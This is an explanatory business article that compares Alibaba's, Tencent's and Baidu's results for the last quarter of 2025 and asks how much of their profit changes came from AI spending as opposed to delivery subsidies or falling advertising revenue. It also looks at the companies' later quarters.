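# AI spending and profits at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu: the results for the last quarter of 2025 and what followed

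## The three companies and what they reported

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are three of the largest internet companies in China. Alibaba built its business on online shopping, Tencent on games and messaging, and Baidu on web search. All three now develop their own large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots, and sell AI services to other businesses. In February and March 2026 they published results for October to December 2025, the December quarter. Net profit fell by about two thirds at both Alibaba and Baidu but rose at Tencent. All three were spending heavily on AI, so many readers took the results as a measure of what it was costing them.

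Baidu reported first, on 26 February, followed by Tencent on 18 March and Alibaba on 19 March. The December quarter is the fourth quarter of the financial year at Baidu and Tencent and the third at Alibaba, whose year ends in March. All three report in renminbi (RMB), also called yuan, which traded at about seven to the US dollar at the end of 2025.

### What each company sells

Alibaba is still mostly a shopping company. According to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), its Chinese e-commerce group, which runs the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces, had revenue of RMB 159.3 billion in the quarter, against RMB 284.8 billion for the whole company. Merchants' payments for advertising and commission made up most of that. Another RMB 20.8 billion came from quick commerce, the delivery of meals and goods within about an hour, which Alibaba had subsidised heavily since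 the spring of 2025. The cloud division, which rents out computing power, storage and AI models, had revenue of RMB 43.3 billion. Overseas shopping sites such as AliExpress added RMB 39.2 billion, and a mixed group of supermarkets, logistics, maps and the Qwen chatbot app RMB 67.3 billion. (The parts add up to more than the total because Alibaba's businesses sell to one another.)

Alibaba's profit is more concentrated in Chinese e-commerce than its revenue is. The company reports each division's adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit that excludes interest, tax, amortisation of acquired intangibles and some other items, but deducts depreciation of equipment. Chinese e-commerce earned RMB 34.6 billion and the cloud RMB 3.9 billion, about a ninth as much. The overseas sites and the mixed group both lost money. Newer results use different division names because Alibaba merged its Chinese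 and overseas shopping groups with its Freshippo supermarkets in the June 2026 quarter (Alibaba, 2026).

Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging and payments app, which had 1.4 billion monthly users at the end of 2025 (counting Weixin, its mainland Chinese version). Tencent's biggest single earner is games, including *Honour of Kings* and *Delta Force*. Its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) puts games revenue at RMB 59.3 billion for the December quarter, a little under a third of the total. Music subscriptions, live streaming and similar services brought in RMB 30.6 billion, and advertising brought in RMB 41.1 billion. The remaining RMB 60.8 billion came from a division that combines payments, loans and wealth management with "business services", meaning cloud computing and the fees Tencent charges shops that trade inside WeChat. Tencent gives a growth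 rate for business services but no amount, so the exact size of its cloud business is not public.

Baidu, a much smaller company, runs China's best-known search engine. It describes the traditional core of its business as an auction in which advertisers bid for a prominent place among search results or in a news feed, and pay for each click. It also sells cloud computing, controls the video-streaming service iQIYI and operates Apollo Go, a fleet of driverless taxis. In its fourth-quarter release, Baidu (2026) divided its revenue, excluding iQIYI's, into new categories. The "AI-powered business" had revenue of RMB 11.3 billion, the "legacy business", mainly traditional advertising, had RMB 12.3 billion, and the remainder was RMB 2.5 billion. iQIYI added RMB 6.8 billion. Apollo Go completed 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the quarter, but Baidu did not publish its revenue.

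The new categories support Baidu's effort to have investors judge it by AI and cloud computing instead of search, which Lin described in *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth*. Lin observed that the shift was easier to see in Baidu's internal revenue mix than in its consolidated results. The AI label is broad. Besides cloud infrastructure, it includes Baidu Drive, an online storage service, and advertising that Baidu sells through AI agents and computer-generated presenters. Baidu (2026) announced that the AI-powered business had passed half of revenue outside iQIYI by the next quarter.

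### The headline figures

The table gives the December quarter of 2025 in billions of RMB, with the December quarter of 2024 in brackets.

| | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 284.8 (280.2), +2% | 194.4 (172.4), +13% | 32.7 (34.1), −4% |
| Operating profit | 10.6 (41.2), −74% | 60.3 (51.5), +17% | 1.5 (3.9), −62% |
| Net profit | 15.6 (46.4), −66% | 58.3 (51.3), +14% | 1.8 (5.2), −66% |
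| Adjusted net profit | 16.7 (51.1), −67% | 64.7 (55.3), +17% | 3.9 (6.7), −42% |
| Growth in cloud or AI revenue | +36% (cloud) | +22% (business services) | +48% (AI-powered business, full year) |

Net profit for Tencent and Baidu is the part that belongs to the company's shareholders, excluding the share of outside investors in its subsidiaries. For Alibaba it is total net profit, which fell by the widely quoted 66%; the shareholders' part fell 67%. Alibaba's sale of two retail chains, Sun Art and Intime, also lowered its reported revenue growth. Without them in either year, revenue would have grown 9%.

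The three percentages in the bottom row measure different things. Alibaba's covers its whole cloud division, including ordinary storage and computing. Sales of AI products within that division more than doubled, but Alibaba did not give the amounts. Tencent's includes shop fees. Baidu's is for all of 2025, because Baidu gave no year-earlier quarter for its AI-powered business as a whole. More than half of that business's growth came from AI-based advertising, which rose from RMB 2.4 billion to RMB 9.8 billion over the year. Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure, the closest match to Alibaba's cloud, grew 34%. *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs* (2026), a newsletter comparison from CIW, mistakenly set the AI-powered business's 43% share of revenue in the December quarter against 26% "a year ago", when the 26% is the share for the whole of 2024.

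### Why one quarter has several profits

Companies report profit at several stages, and Alibaba's figures differ widely from one stage to the next. Its adjusted EBITA was RMB 23.4 billion. From that it subtracted RMB 2.4 billion of pay in shares, RMB 0.8 billion for intangible assets, and RMB 9.5 billion for impairment of goodwill. Goodwill is the premium a company paid for businesses it bought, and an impairment is a one-time charge it takes when it judges an asset to be worth less than its value in the accounts. These deductions left operating profit of RMB 10.6 billion. Alibaba then added RMB 16.2 billion of interest and investment income, more than its operations had earned, and subtracted tax, interest and smaller items to reach net profit of RMB 15.6 billion. Investment gains softened the fall in net profit, which was 66%, compared with 74% for operating profit.

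Adjusted net profit is meant to exclude items the company regards as one-off or non-cash. Alibaba and Baidu call it "non-GAAP" and Tencent calls it "non-IFRS", after the accounting rules they depart from. Alibaba's adjustments almost cancelled out, because it subtracted RMB 14.3 billion of gains on investments and added back RMB 13.1 billion of impairments and related charges.

At Baidu they did not. To reach its adjusted profit, Baidu added RMB 2.1 billion to a net profit of RMB 1.8 billion. The largest items were a RMB 0.9 billion loss on the value of investments, RMB 0.7 billion of severance pay and RMB 0.7 billion of pay in shares. A year earlier it had added RMB 1.5 billion to a net profit of RMB 5.2 billion. Net profit therefore fell by RMB 3.4 billion, or 66%, and adjusted profit by RMB 2.8 billion, or 42%. Caixin's *Baidu Profit Plunges 42% as AI Push Erodes Core Ad Business* (2026)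 used the adjusted figure, while Dou (2026), in *Baidu's Net Profit Plummets 65% in Fourth Quarter*, used net profit, rounded slightly differently.

Net profit and adjusted net profit can move in opposite directions. Caixin's *Spending on AI, New Businesses Eats Into Profits of China's Tech Giants* (2026) reported that in the following quarter, January to March 2026, Alibaba's net profit more than doubled to RMB 25.5 billion, helped by one-time gains, while its adjusted net profit fell from RMB 29.8 billion to RMB 86 million. The adjusted figure is usually the better guide to the effect of spending, because stock market swings do not distort it. But each company chooses its own exclusions (Baidu leaves out severance pay, Tencent leaves out certain charitable donations), so the adjusted row of the table is more reliable for comparing one company's results over the years than for comparing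 the three companies.

### How AI spending reaches profit

Companies account for AI spending in two ways. They deduct expenses such as engineers' salaries, chatbot advertising and rented computing from profit in the period when they use them. Spending on servers, chips and data centres is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on assets that last. Companies deduct the cost of these assets through a yearly charge called depreciation, which spreads it over the time they expect the equipment to last, rather than all at once when they buy it.

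Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure. It falls by the full price of a server when the company pays for it, rather than spreading that price over time.

An invented example shows how much the route matters. One company spends RMB 10 billion on servers it expects to last five years, and another spends the same amount on marketing. Both pay in cash at the start of year one. The example excludes tax, running costs and any revenue from the spending, and the servers have no resale value.

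| Effect, in RMB billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers: profit | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Servers: free cash flow | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marketing: profit | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marketing: free cash flow | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The servers and the marketing campaign use the same amount of cash, but the campaign reduces first-year profit by five times as much. The gap can be wider in a single quarter. The servers reduce profit by RMB 0.5 billion in their first three months, while a campaign that runs entirely within those months reduces it by RMB 10 billion. A sudden fall in quarterly profit is therefore more likely to come from spending that is charged against profit immediately, such as marketing, than from a new data centre.

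The full effect of equipment spending on profit comes later. If the first company buys another RMB 10 billion of servers every year, depreciation is RMB 2 billion in year one, RMB 4 billion in year two and RMB 10 billion by year five. Depreciation can keep rising for a while even after the company cuts its purchases, because the older machines are still on the books. Adjusted EBITDA, which all three companies also publish, excludes depreciation, so the servers in the example never reduce it. In the December quarter, Alibaba's adjusted EBITDA fell 45%, while its adjusted EBITA fell 57%.

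The five-year life is a judgement, and Baidu's annual report (2026) lists the useful lives and impairment of long-lived assets among the estimates that management has to make. With a four-year life, the servers would cost RMB 2.5 billion a year instead of RMB 2 billion. An impairment also changes the annual charge. Suppose that after two years, with RMB 6 billion still to charge, the company decides the servers are worth only RMB 3 billion. It takes a RMB 3 billion charge at once and then RMB 1 billion a year for the remaining three years. If its adjusted profit excludes impairments, as Baidu's does, the servers reduce adjusted profit by RMB 7 billion in total, though the company paid RMB 10 billion for them. Baidu took an impairment of RMB 16.2 billion on long-lived assets in the September quarter.

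Real capital expenditure is more complicated than in the example. Tencent's figure includes land, offices and intellectual property as well as computers, so not all of it is spending on AI. The companies also calculate free cash flow differently. Baidu subtracts only capital expenditure from operating cash flow. Tencent had RMB 66.5 billion of operating cash flow in the December quarter and subtracted RMB 22.4 billion for capital expenditure, RMB 8.1 billion for films, music and other media content, and RMB 2.0 billion for leases, which left RMB 34.0 billion. Alibaba does not deduct spending on land and office campuses, so only RMB 25.4 billion of its RMB 29.0 billion in capital expenditure that quarter counted against free cash flow.

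A fall in profit alongside a rise in AI spending does not show that one caused the other. Alibaba was subsidising quick commerce in the same months, and Baidu's traditional advertising was shrinking. Capital expenditure in the December quarter was also lower than a year earlier at all three companies: RMB 25.4 billion against RMB 31.4 billion at Alibaba (on its free-cash-flow definition), RMB 19.6 billion against RMB 36.6 billion at Tencent, and RMB 2.0 billion against RMB 2.3 billion at Baidu. Over longer periods it had risen, at Baidu from RMB 8.1 billion in 2024 to RMB 12.1 billion in 2025, and that earlier spending is depreciated in later quarters. To work out AI's share of a change in profit, one would need to know how much more AI expense each company recorded than a year before, by both routes, and how much the AI brought in.

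## Four readings of the results

Most people who wrote about the December quarter had no such breakdown, and they reached different conclusions. Many reporters blamed AI spending for the fall in profits. Alibaba and some commentators pointed instead to delivery subsidies and weak consumer spending, and others blamed Baidu's fall on its shrinking advertising business. Executives at all three companies argued that AI spending is an investment that should pay off over several years, while sceptics doubted that it would pay off at all. Several of the people below hold more than one of these views.

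### AI is squeezing profits

On this reading, AI costs money now and brings in little so far, which reduces profit. Nikkei Asia's *Alibaba Q4 profit slides 66%, missing estimates* (2026) linked the fall to massive investment in AI and to the cash Alibaba was spending to compete with Meituan in delivery. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) also cited both AI and rapid delivery. Qu's *Baidu Profit Drops as Revenue Decline Continues* described Baidu's advertising business as slowing while the company invested heavily in AI, self-driving technology and chips.

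Alibaba's accounts give this view some support. The mixed group of businesses that includes the Qwen app lost RMB 9.8 billion, compared with RMB 3.2 billion a year earlier. On its earnings call, Alibaba (2026) attributed the loss mainly to spending on technology businesses, including the Qwen models and app.

Some of the pressure on Alibaba's profit came from Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay. Alibaba owns a third of Ant and includes that share of Ant's profit in its own, one quarter late. Ant's profit for July to September 2025 fell 91%, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026), and its contribution to Alibaba was only RMB 393 million. A fall of that size implies that Ant contributed about RMB 4 billion less than a year earlier. But Ant was also spending on health care and losing money on investments, so AI accounts for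 only part of that decline.

Caixin reported that Baidu's AI push was reducing its core advertising revenue faster than it could create new growth. When a search page answers a user's question directly, the user has less reason to click on advertisements. If that is what happened, AI has hurt Baidu's profit by more than the company's AI budget shows, because the budget leaves out the lost advertising revenue.

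Caixin's own figures are also consistent with other causes. Monthly users of the Baidu app fell from 708 million in September 2025 to 679 million in December, which could mean that users were leaving for other companies' apps. An AI-generated timeline attached to the article dates the pressure on advertising to the second quarter of 2024 and attributes it to a weak economy and competition from short-video platforms. Baidu's own AI may have made the decline worse, but the article does not separate its effect from those of the other causes.

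Caixin made a similar diagnosis of China's technology companies in May, after the March 2026 quarter, and again grouped AI with other new businesses, as people who hold this view often do. They are probably right that AI spending reduced profits, but few of them say by how much.

### Profits were lost mainly elsewhere

In its results announcement, Alibaba (2026) attributed the 57% fall in adjusted EBITA mainly to investment in "quick commerce, user experiences, and technology", partly offset by better results in the cloud business. It attributed the 71% fall in free cash flow to quick commerce alone. Alibaba did not mention AI by name in either explanation. The division figures fit these explanations, since Chinese e-commerce accounted for RMB 25.8 billion of the RMB 31.5 billion fall in adjusted EBITA, while the cloud division's profit rose by a quarter.

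Jiang Fan, who runs Alibaba's e-commerce business, told analysts about problems unrelated to AI: weak consumer spending, a warm winter, a late Chinese New Year and a longer promotional season in which Alibaba spent more on incentives for shoppers (translation by The Low Down, 2026).

Commentators outside the company reached a similar conclusion. In *Alibaba earnings come under pressure despite AI and cloud gains*, Lin called the cloud "the clearest offset" and identified heavy spending on commerce as the main problem. Quick commerce revenue rose 56%, but revenue from merchants' advertising and commissions rose only 1%. Sales and marketing costs rose from 15.2% of revenue to 25.3% as Alibaba spent more on promotions. In Lin's view, Alibaba was spending heavily to keep its shoppers and had gained little from it so far.

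The main difficulty is the word "technology". Alibaba did not define it or "user experiences", and both could include AI. The written announcement listed quick commerce first and technology last, but on the earnings call the chief financial officer, Toby Xu, began with "technology related innovation initiatives" and then turned to quick commerce. Jiang told analysts that the e-commerce business was itself investing in AI for shoppers and merchants, so AI spending may account for part of its lost profit. Lin's marketing figure covers the whole company, so it would also include any advertising for the Qwen app.

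Dou linked Baidu's fall in profit to the contraction of its traditional businesses and described AI as a growing source of income. Dou and Caixin disagreed about AI's part in the decline in advertising revenue. If advertisers were already leaving for short-video platforms, Baidu would have lost that profit even if it had spent nothing on AI.

### The spending is upfront investment

On Tencent's earnings call of 18 March, its president, Martin Lau, made the fullest case for patience. He separated AI spending into two kinds. The first improves Tencent's existing products, and he said it was already earning a very good return. Advertising revenue grew 19% in 2025, compared with 14% for the Chinese industry, and games revenue grew 22%, compared with 7% for the industry worldwide. Lau credited AI with part of the growth in both, though hit games such as *Delta Force* also helped.

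The other kind goes into new AI products, chiefly the Hunyuan models and the Yuanbao chatbot. These cost RMB 7 billion in the December quarter and RMB 18 billion in 2025, and Tencent expected to more than double that spending in 2026. The figures exclude AI for existing products and the AI chips that Tencent rents to cloud customers. Lau described this money as "conceptually similar" to capital expenditure or to buying a stake in another company. Money spent on building a model may bring in sales only years later, whereas the cost of running a game supports sales in the same month. Lau therefore asked investors to view the effect of new AI products separately from the profits of the existing businesses.

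Comparing spending on AI products to capital expenditure is reasonable up to a point, but treating it that way would only delay its effect on profit. Servers also have an expected working life, whereas nobody knows how long a model will stay worth using. Tencent was already testing Hunyuan 3.0 as the successor to 2.0. If it has to build a better model every year to keep its users, the spending looks much more like an ordinary running cost.

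#### The Tencent Cloud precedent

Lau's main evidence was Tencent Cloud. It entered the market late and for some years put revenue growth first, which led to significant losses. In 2022 Tencent restructured it and cut back on low-value work, such as reselling other companies' products and customising projects for individual clients. This held back its growth for several quarters. It broke even in 2024 and made an adjusted operating profit of RMB 5 billion in 2025. Lau called the early losses a fixed sum that Tencent had to spend to create a successful business, and said he saw the spending on new AI products the same way.

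This is a single example, and Lau chose it after it had succeeded. Lau also mentioned games, payments and long-form video as businesses that Tencent had built up over time, but didn't mention any failures. To estimate the odds that new AI products will succeed, an investor would want to know about every business that Tencent carried through years of losses, including any that it later closed.

Tencent Cloud lost money while it was chasing revenue, and broke even two years after it began turning away unprofitable work. Hunyuan and Yuanbao might likewise become profitable once Tencent cuts back, but it planned to spend more in 2026. Cloud customers were also already paying for the service, whereas most of the revenue expected from new AI products has not yet come in.

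Lau did not give Tencent Cloud's total losses, so outsiders cannot work out the return. Its 2025 profit is also small compared with the new spending, which would exceed RMB 36 billion in 2026 if it more than doubled. A business that earned RMB 5 billion a year would need over seven years to recover that one year's spending. The precedent does show that Tencent's managers will give up growth to make a business profitable, and they have made it easier for investors to check on them by publishing the cost of new AI products.

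#### Alibaba's $100 billion goal

On 19 March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set a goal of more than $100 billion in combined AI and cloud revenue from outside customers within five years.

Wu's wording left some doubt about whether this meant $100 billion a year or $100 billion in total. AP reported it as revenue "over the next five years", while Caixin (2026) reported an annual target. Only the annual target would be ambitious. Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers had passed RMB 100 billion in the first eleven months of the financial year, a rate of roughly RMB 110 billion a year. Growth of only 8% or 9% a year would bring in a total of $100 billion, or about RMB 700 billion, over five years, while reaching that amount in the fifth year alone would require growth of about 45% a year. The growth rate in the December quarter was 35%, up from 29% in the quarter before. Five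 years at 35% would take annual revenue to about $70 billion.

Wu's case for faster growth is that AI would let Alibaba draw on much larger company budgets. Businesses have traditionally spent only around 5% of their revenue on cloud services and software. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now do some of employees' work, and Wu said many companies had begun to treat the cost of agents as part of production or research. He expected growth from three sources: charging customers to use Alibaba's models, supplying private systems to companies that want to keep AI in-house, and selling ordinary computing and storage for agents to run on.

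Wu was more cautious about profit. Wu told analysts that cloud margins should improve as the business grows and uses more of Alibaba's own chips, but perhaps in jumps, and that money invested now might take one or two years to produce much growth. That delay is plausible for data centres and new models. It also means that weak results in 2026 would not count against the plan, and investors might have to wait until early 2028 for a fair test of the spending.

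#### Baidu's AI-first strategy

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, based his case more on revenue the company had already earned. He wrote in the results filing, quoted by Business Recorder, that AI had become "the new core of Baidu" in 2025 and that its "AI-first strategy takes clear shape". On the earnings call, he said that subscription revenue from renting out AI chips had grown 143% from a year earlier, compared with 128% in the previous quarter, and that AI applications had brought in more than RMB 10 billion over the year. He also presented the planned stock market listing of Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, as confirmation of the company's long-term strategy.

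Li's figures are good evidence that customers want what Baidu sells. But they measure revenue, and a company can raise its revenue quickly while losing money on each sale.

Some outside analysts also accepted the argument for patience. Morningstar, an investment research firm, called it "strategically sound" for Alibaba to give up earnings now in exchange for leadership in AI and quick commerce later. It valued the shares at $258 each, about twice their market price after the results.

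### The returns are unproven

One of the sceptics' best points came from Lau, who told analysts asking about returns that new AI products were not bringing in much revenue yet, especially in China. Americans pay for chatbot subscriptions, and American companies pay high prices for coding agents, but Lau said such customers were much harder to find in China. Lau still expected revenue to follow. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, added that revenue might grow faster than profit in 2026 and that management would be "very comfortable" with that.

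Lin, in *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*, concluded more narrowly that Tencent's existing businesses could clearly pay for the next phase of AI, but that nothing in 2025 proved new AI products could earn profits on the scale of games, advertising or payments. Bloomberg's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth* noted that executives had not given investors concrete investment targets or named specific products.

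Even if customers pay, competition may keep prices low. Tencent's executives told analysts that Chinese cloud companies had long had thin margins because customers could buy the equipment directly from suppliers, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026). They thought this was changing because chip and memory makers had sold their output months or years ahead and were favouring the largest buyers. They said smaller customers therefore had to go to the big cloud companies, several of which had raised prices within the previous day.

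Those price rises are fair evidence against the sceptics' view for 2026, but they come from a shortage and may not last once suppliers catch up. According to Dolphin Research's summary, the executives said users of AI agents can choose between a strong, expensive model and a weaker, cheaper one, and that Hunyuan is only one of the options. Customers can therefore replace a model easily, which makes it hard to charge much for it.

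Sceptics gained more evidence later in the year. Rhodium Group, a research firm, studied 13 listed Chinese companies and expected their capital expenditure on AI to double to RMB 932 billion in 2026. Revenue from their AI labs would cover less than 8% of that spending, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium put the annual revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic report together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared the companies to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

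The 8% figure overstates the gap. It compares one year's revenue with spending on equipment that should last several years, and lab revenue would normally exclude what cloud customers pay to rent computing power, or any improvement in advertising. Still, the labs' revenue would have to grow several times over before it mattered much beside spending on that scale.

By November Li was voicing some of the same concern, warning at a business summit in Shenzhen that fears of an AI bubble could come true if heavy investment did not lead to higher profits for businesses (AsiaOne, *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble*, 2026).

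### How share prices reacted

Shares in all three companies fell around the time of their results. The moves below are not strictly comparable, because one is from premarket trading, one is the day's low and one is a closing price.

| | Share price | Result against analysts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 26 February | −3.8% in US trading before the market opened | Net profit RMB 1.8 billion, forecast 2.6 billion |
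| Tencent, 19 March | Down as much as 6.5% in Hong Kong | Revenue RMB 194.4 billion, forecast 193.5 billion |
| Alibaba, 19 March | −7.1% at the US close | Revenue RMB 284.8 billion, forecast 290.7 billion |

The Baidu figure comes from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article. The summary also gives a 4.27% fall in Hong Kong, but that may have happened before Baidu published its results.

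A one-day share price move can show how the news compared with what investors expected. Alibaba's fall is easy to understand because its adjusted earnings per US-traded share were 39% below the forecast. But the fall cannot show which part of the news mattered, because investors learned about the weak profit, the cost of deliveries and the $100 billion goal on the same day. It would fit any of the four views.

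Tencent's case is more informative. Its revenue was slightly above the forecast and its profit had risen, yet the shares fell, which suggests that investors disliked what they heard about 2026. Tencent had announced more spending on AI and smaller share buybacks, and the smaller buybacks could lower the price whatever investors thought of AI. Bloomberg also reported that investors had rushed to buy the stock during the previous week out of enthusiasm for AI agents, so some of the fall may only have reversed that week's rise.

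Investors' opinion changed quickly. In May Alibaba reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of AI, and Wu said it would probably spend "far, far" more than planned. Investors were still won over, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). They had also heard that annual recurring revenue from AI models and services should reach RMB 10 billion in June. Neither reaction shows whether the spending will be profitable, which depends on future revenue.

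### Where the views part

Those who blame AI for the fall in profit and those who blame deliveries disagree about what Alibaba would have earned with the same subsidies and no extra AI spending. Later quarters can help to settle this because the two costs can change separately. Alibaba intended to keep investing in quick commerce for two more years and expected the business to become profitable only in the year ending March 2029, but it also said the economics of each order were improving. If deliveries caused most of the fall, profit should recover as delivery losses shrink, even while AI spending rises. If AI spending caused most of it, smaller delivery losses will do little to raise profit, and the losses of the group that includes Qwen should keep growing.

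The disagreement about Baidu is over why its advertising revenue fell. If the economy and rival platforms caused the decline, it should ease when conditions improve. If Baidu's own AI caused it, advertising revenue should keep falling as AI answers more searches, and new AI revenue will have to replace it.

Lau's reading is harder to tell apart from the sceptics', because both expect new AI products to hold down Tencent's profit in 2026. In the September quarter its revenue rose 8% and adjusted profit fell 6%, according to Eastmoney's *从最新季报看互联网大厂AI转型现状* (2026). That was worse than the slower profit growth Mitchell had warned of, but either side could explain it. They disagree about what happens afterwards. Lau is right only if the new products start earning revenue and their costs grow more slowly, while the existing businesses keep increasing their profits. Wu is right only if cloud and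 AI revenue from outside customers grows faster than the 35% of the December quarter, with better margins. The sceptics expect that more people will use AI without paying much for it, or that price cuts and the cost of the next model will cancel out whatever they do pay.

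## How much of Alibaba's profit fall came from AI

AI probably accounted for between a fifth and a third of the fall in Alibaba's operating profit in the December quarter, and quick commerce for most of the rest. Alibaba doesn't publish its total AI spending or its quick commerce losses, so both shares are estimates based on the results of its divisions. AI became the larger cause in the next two quarters. By September 2026 profit was recovering, mainly because quick commerce losses had shrunk.

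### The divisions where profit fell

Adjusted EBITA is the most useful measure here, because it leaves out investment gains and Alibaba reports it for each division. It fell by RMB 31.5 billion in the December quarter. The table shows Alibaba's figures in billions of RMB.

| | December quarter 2024 | December quarter 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese e-commerce | 60.4 | 34.6 | −25.8 |
| Mixed group ("All others"), including Qwen | −3.2 | −9.8 | −6.6 |
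| Unallocated costs | −0.2 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Adjustment for sales between divisions | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| International commerce | −5.0 | −2.0 | +2.9 |
| Cloud | 3.1 | 3.9 | +0.8 |
| Total | 54.9 | 23.4 | −31.5 |

The first four lines worsened by a combined RMB 35.2 billion, and improvements at the overseas sites and the cloud division offset RMB 3.7 billion of that. Profit fell far more in Chinese e-commerce than in any other division, by an amount equal to 82% of the net fall.

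Unallocated costs are mostly head-office costs, though they could include AI spending. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, they rose because of one-off share awards at Ele.me, the delivery business that Alibaba renamed Taobao Instant Commerce that quarter. The accounts support this explanation. Adjusted EBITA excludes share awards only if they are non-cash, and the cost of the awards it includes rose from RMB 0.5 billion to RMB 2.5 billion. Most of the increase in unallocated costs therefore came from the delivery business rather than AI.

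### Quick commerce

Alibaba launched Taobao Instant Commerce at the end of April 2025, adding fast delivery of meals and groceries to its main shopping app. It was competing with Meituan, the market leader, and JD.com, an online retailer that had started delivering meals earlier that year. All three companies subsidised orders heavily to win customers.

A delivery business can grow quickly while losing more money. In a hypothetical order, a customer buys lunch for RMB 30. The platform collects RMB 6 in commission from the restaurant and RMB 3 from the customer for delivery, and pays the courier RMB 7, which leaves it RMB 2. If it also gives the customer a coupon worth RMB 8, it loses RMB 6. Twice as many such orders would double the loss. When Alibaba talks about better "unit economics", it means a smaller loss, or a larger profit, on each order. It can achieve this with smaller coupons,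 cheaper delivery or more expensive orders.

Alibaba accepted the losses partly because people who open Taobao to order lunch may also buy other things. In November 2025 Alibaba credited deliveries with a rapid increase in the app's monthly shoppers. It also aimed to raise the value of quick commerce orders to RMB 1 trillion within three years, according to VectorShift. Merchants' spending on advertising and commission had barely grown, so the extra visitors had not yet brought the older business much more revenue.

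The cost is clearest in sales and marketing expenses, which rose by RMB 29.3 billion, from RMB 42.7 billion to RMB 71.9 billion. That increase was almost as large as the fall in adjusted EBITA. Alibaba attributed it mainly to "user experiences" in Chinese e-commerce and did not mention deliveries. But Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gave "more efficient investment in Taobao Instant Commerce" as one reason marketing expenses later fell, so they must include at least part of the delivery subsidies. They do not include the full cost, because Alibaba subtracts other subsidies directly from quick commerce revenue.

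#### How much deliveries cost

Earlier quarters give a rough idea of the loss. Between April and September 2024, before the subsidies began, Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce division earned an average of RMB 46.5 billion a quarter. In the September quarter of 2025 it earned RMB 10.5 billion, about RMB 36 billion less. Alibaba then told investors it would invest significantly less in quick commerce in the December quarter. It did, and the division's profit shortfall against the year before narrowed to RMB 25.8 billion.

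Deliveries caused only part of that shortfall. Jiang Fan had told analysts that Alibaba was also spending more on incentives for ordinary shoppers, and the division was investing in technology. If those two items together cost up to about RMB 6 billion, deliveries reduced the division's profit by RMB 20 billion to RMB 25 billion. Including the Ele.me share awards, deliveries cost RMB 22 billion to RMB 27 billion more than a year earlier. The total loss on deliveries could be larger, since Ele.me may already have been losing money in 2024.

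Morningstar reported that Alibaba expected quick commerce to start generating cash by the financial year ending in March 2028, a year before it was due to make a profit.

### Where AI appears in the accounts

The mixed group is the best place to look for AI spending because, until the June 2026 reorganisation, it included the Qwen app and the laboratories that develop Alibaba's models. Alibaba attributed the group's larger loss mainly to investment in "technology businesses", partly offset by better results at its logistics company, Cainiao, and its film and entertainment business. The loss grew from about RMB 1.4 billion in the June quarter of 2025 to RMB 3.4 billion in September, RMB 9.8 billion in December and RMB 21.2 billion in March 2026.

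The mixed group's total can hide AI spending, because its other businesses sometimes make money. Alibaba later published separate figures showing that its AI laboratories and applications, including Qwen, lost RMB 3.2 billion in the June quarter of 2025. The mixed group as a whole lost less than half of that, so its other businesses must have earned nearly RMB 2 billion.

Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce business also spends money on AI, but Alibaba does not report this separately from other technology spending. AI is unlikely to be a large part of the RMB 25.8 billion, because product development expenses, which include research staff and technology infrastructure, rose by only RMB 0.8 billion across the whole company in the December quarter. This is not conclusive, since Alibaba can also record AI costs under marketing or cost of revenue. But product development expenses rose by RMB 7.5 billion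 in the June quarter of 2026, when Alibaba's AI spending accelerated, so AI spending does affect them.

AI spending also lowers profit through depreciation. The gap between adjusted EBITDA and adjusted EBITA, which is mainly depreciation, widened from RMB 7.2 billion to RMB 10.7 billion. Servers probably account for most of this increase. Their depreciation may even have risen by more than RMB 3.5 billion, because the 2024 figure still included depreciation on the buildings and fittings of Sun Art and Intime, the retail chains Alibaba later sold.

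Adding this RMB 3.5 billion to the losses in the first table would count it twice, because each division's adjusted EBITA is already net of depreciation. The cloud division's profit rose by RMB 0.8 billion even after depreciation, so its customers were more than covering the extra cost of the machines it rents to them.

### An estimate of AI's share

The low estimate below treats the mixed group's entire extra loss as AI spending and attributes all of the growth in cloud profit to AI. The high estimate attributes none of that growth to AI. It also assumes that better results at Cainiao and elsewhere offset RMB 2 billion of extra AI spending, and that AI cost the Chinese e-commerce business another RMB 2 billion.

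| Effect on adjusted EBITA, in RMB billion | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Larger loss in the mixed group | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| AI spending hidden by gains elsewhere in that group | 0 | −2.0 |
| AI spending inside Chinese e-commerce | 0 | −2.0 |
| Growth in cloud profit | +0.8 | 0 |
| Total | −5.8 | −10.6 |
| Share of the RMB 31.5 billion fall | 18% | 34% |

With the same delivery subsidies and no extra AI spending, adjusted EBITA would have been about RMB 29 billion to RMB 34 billion, a fall of 38% to 47% compared with the actual 57%. With the same AI spending and no extra delivery costs, it would have been about RMB 45 billion to RMB 50 billion, a fall of 8% to 17%. Deliveries therefore caused most of the fall this quarter, though AI spending alone would have caused a noticeable drop.

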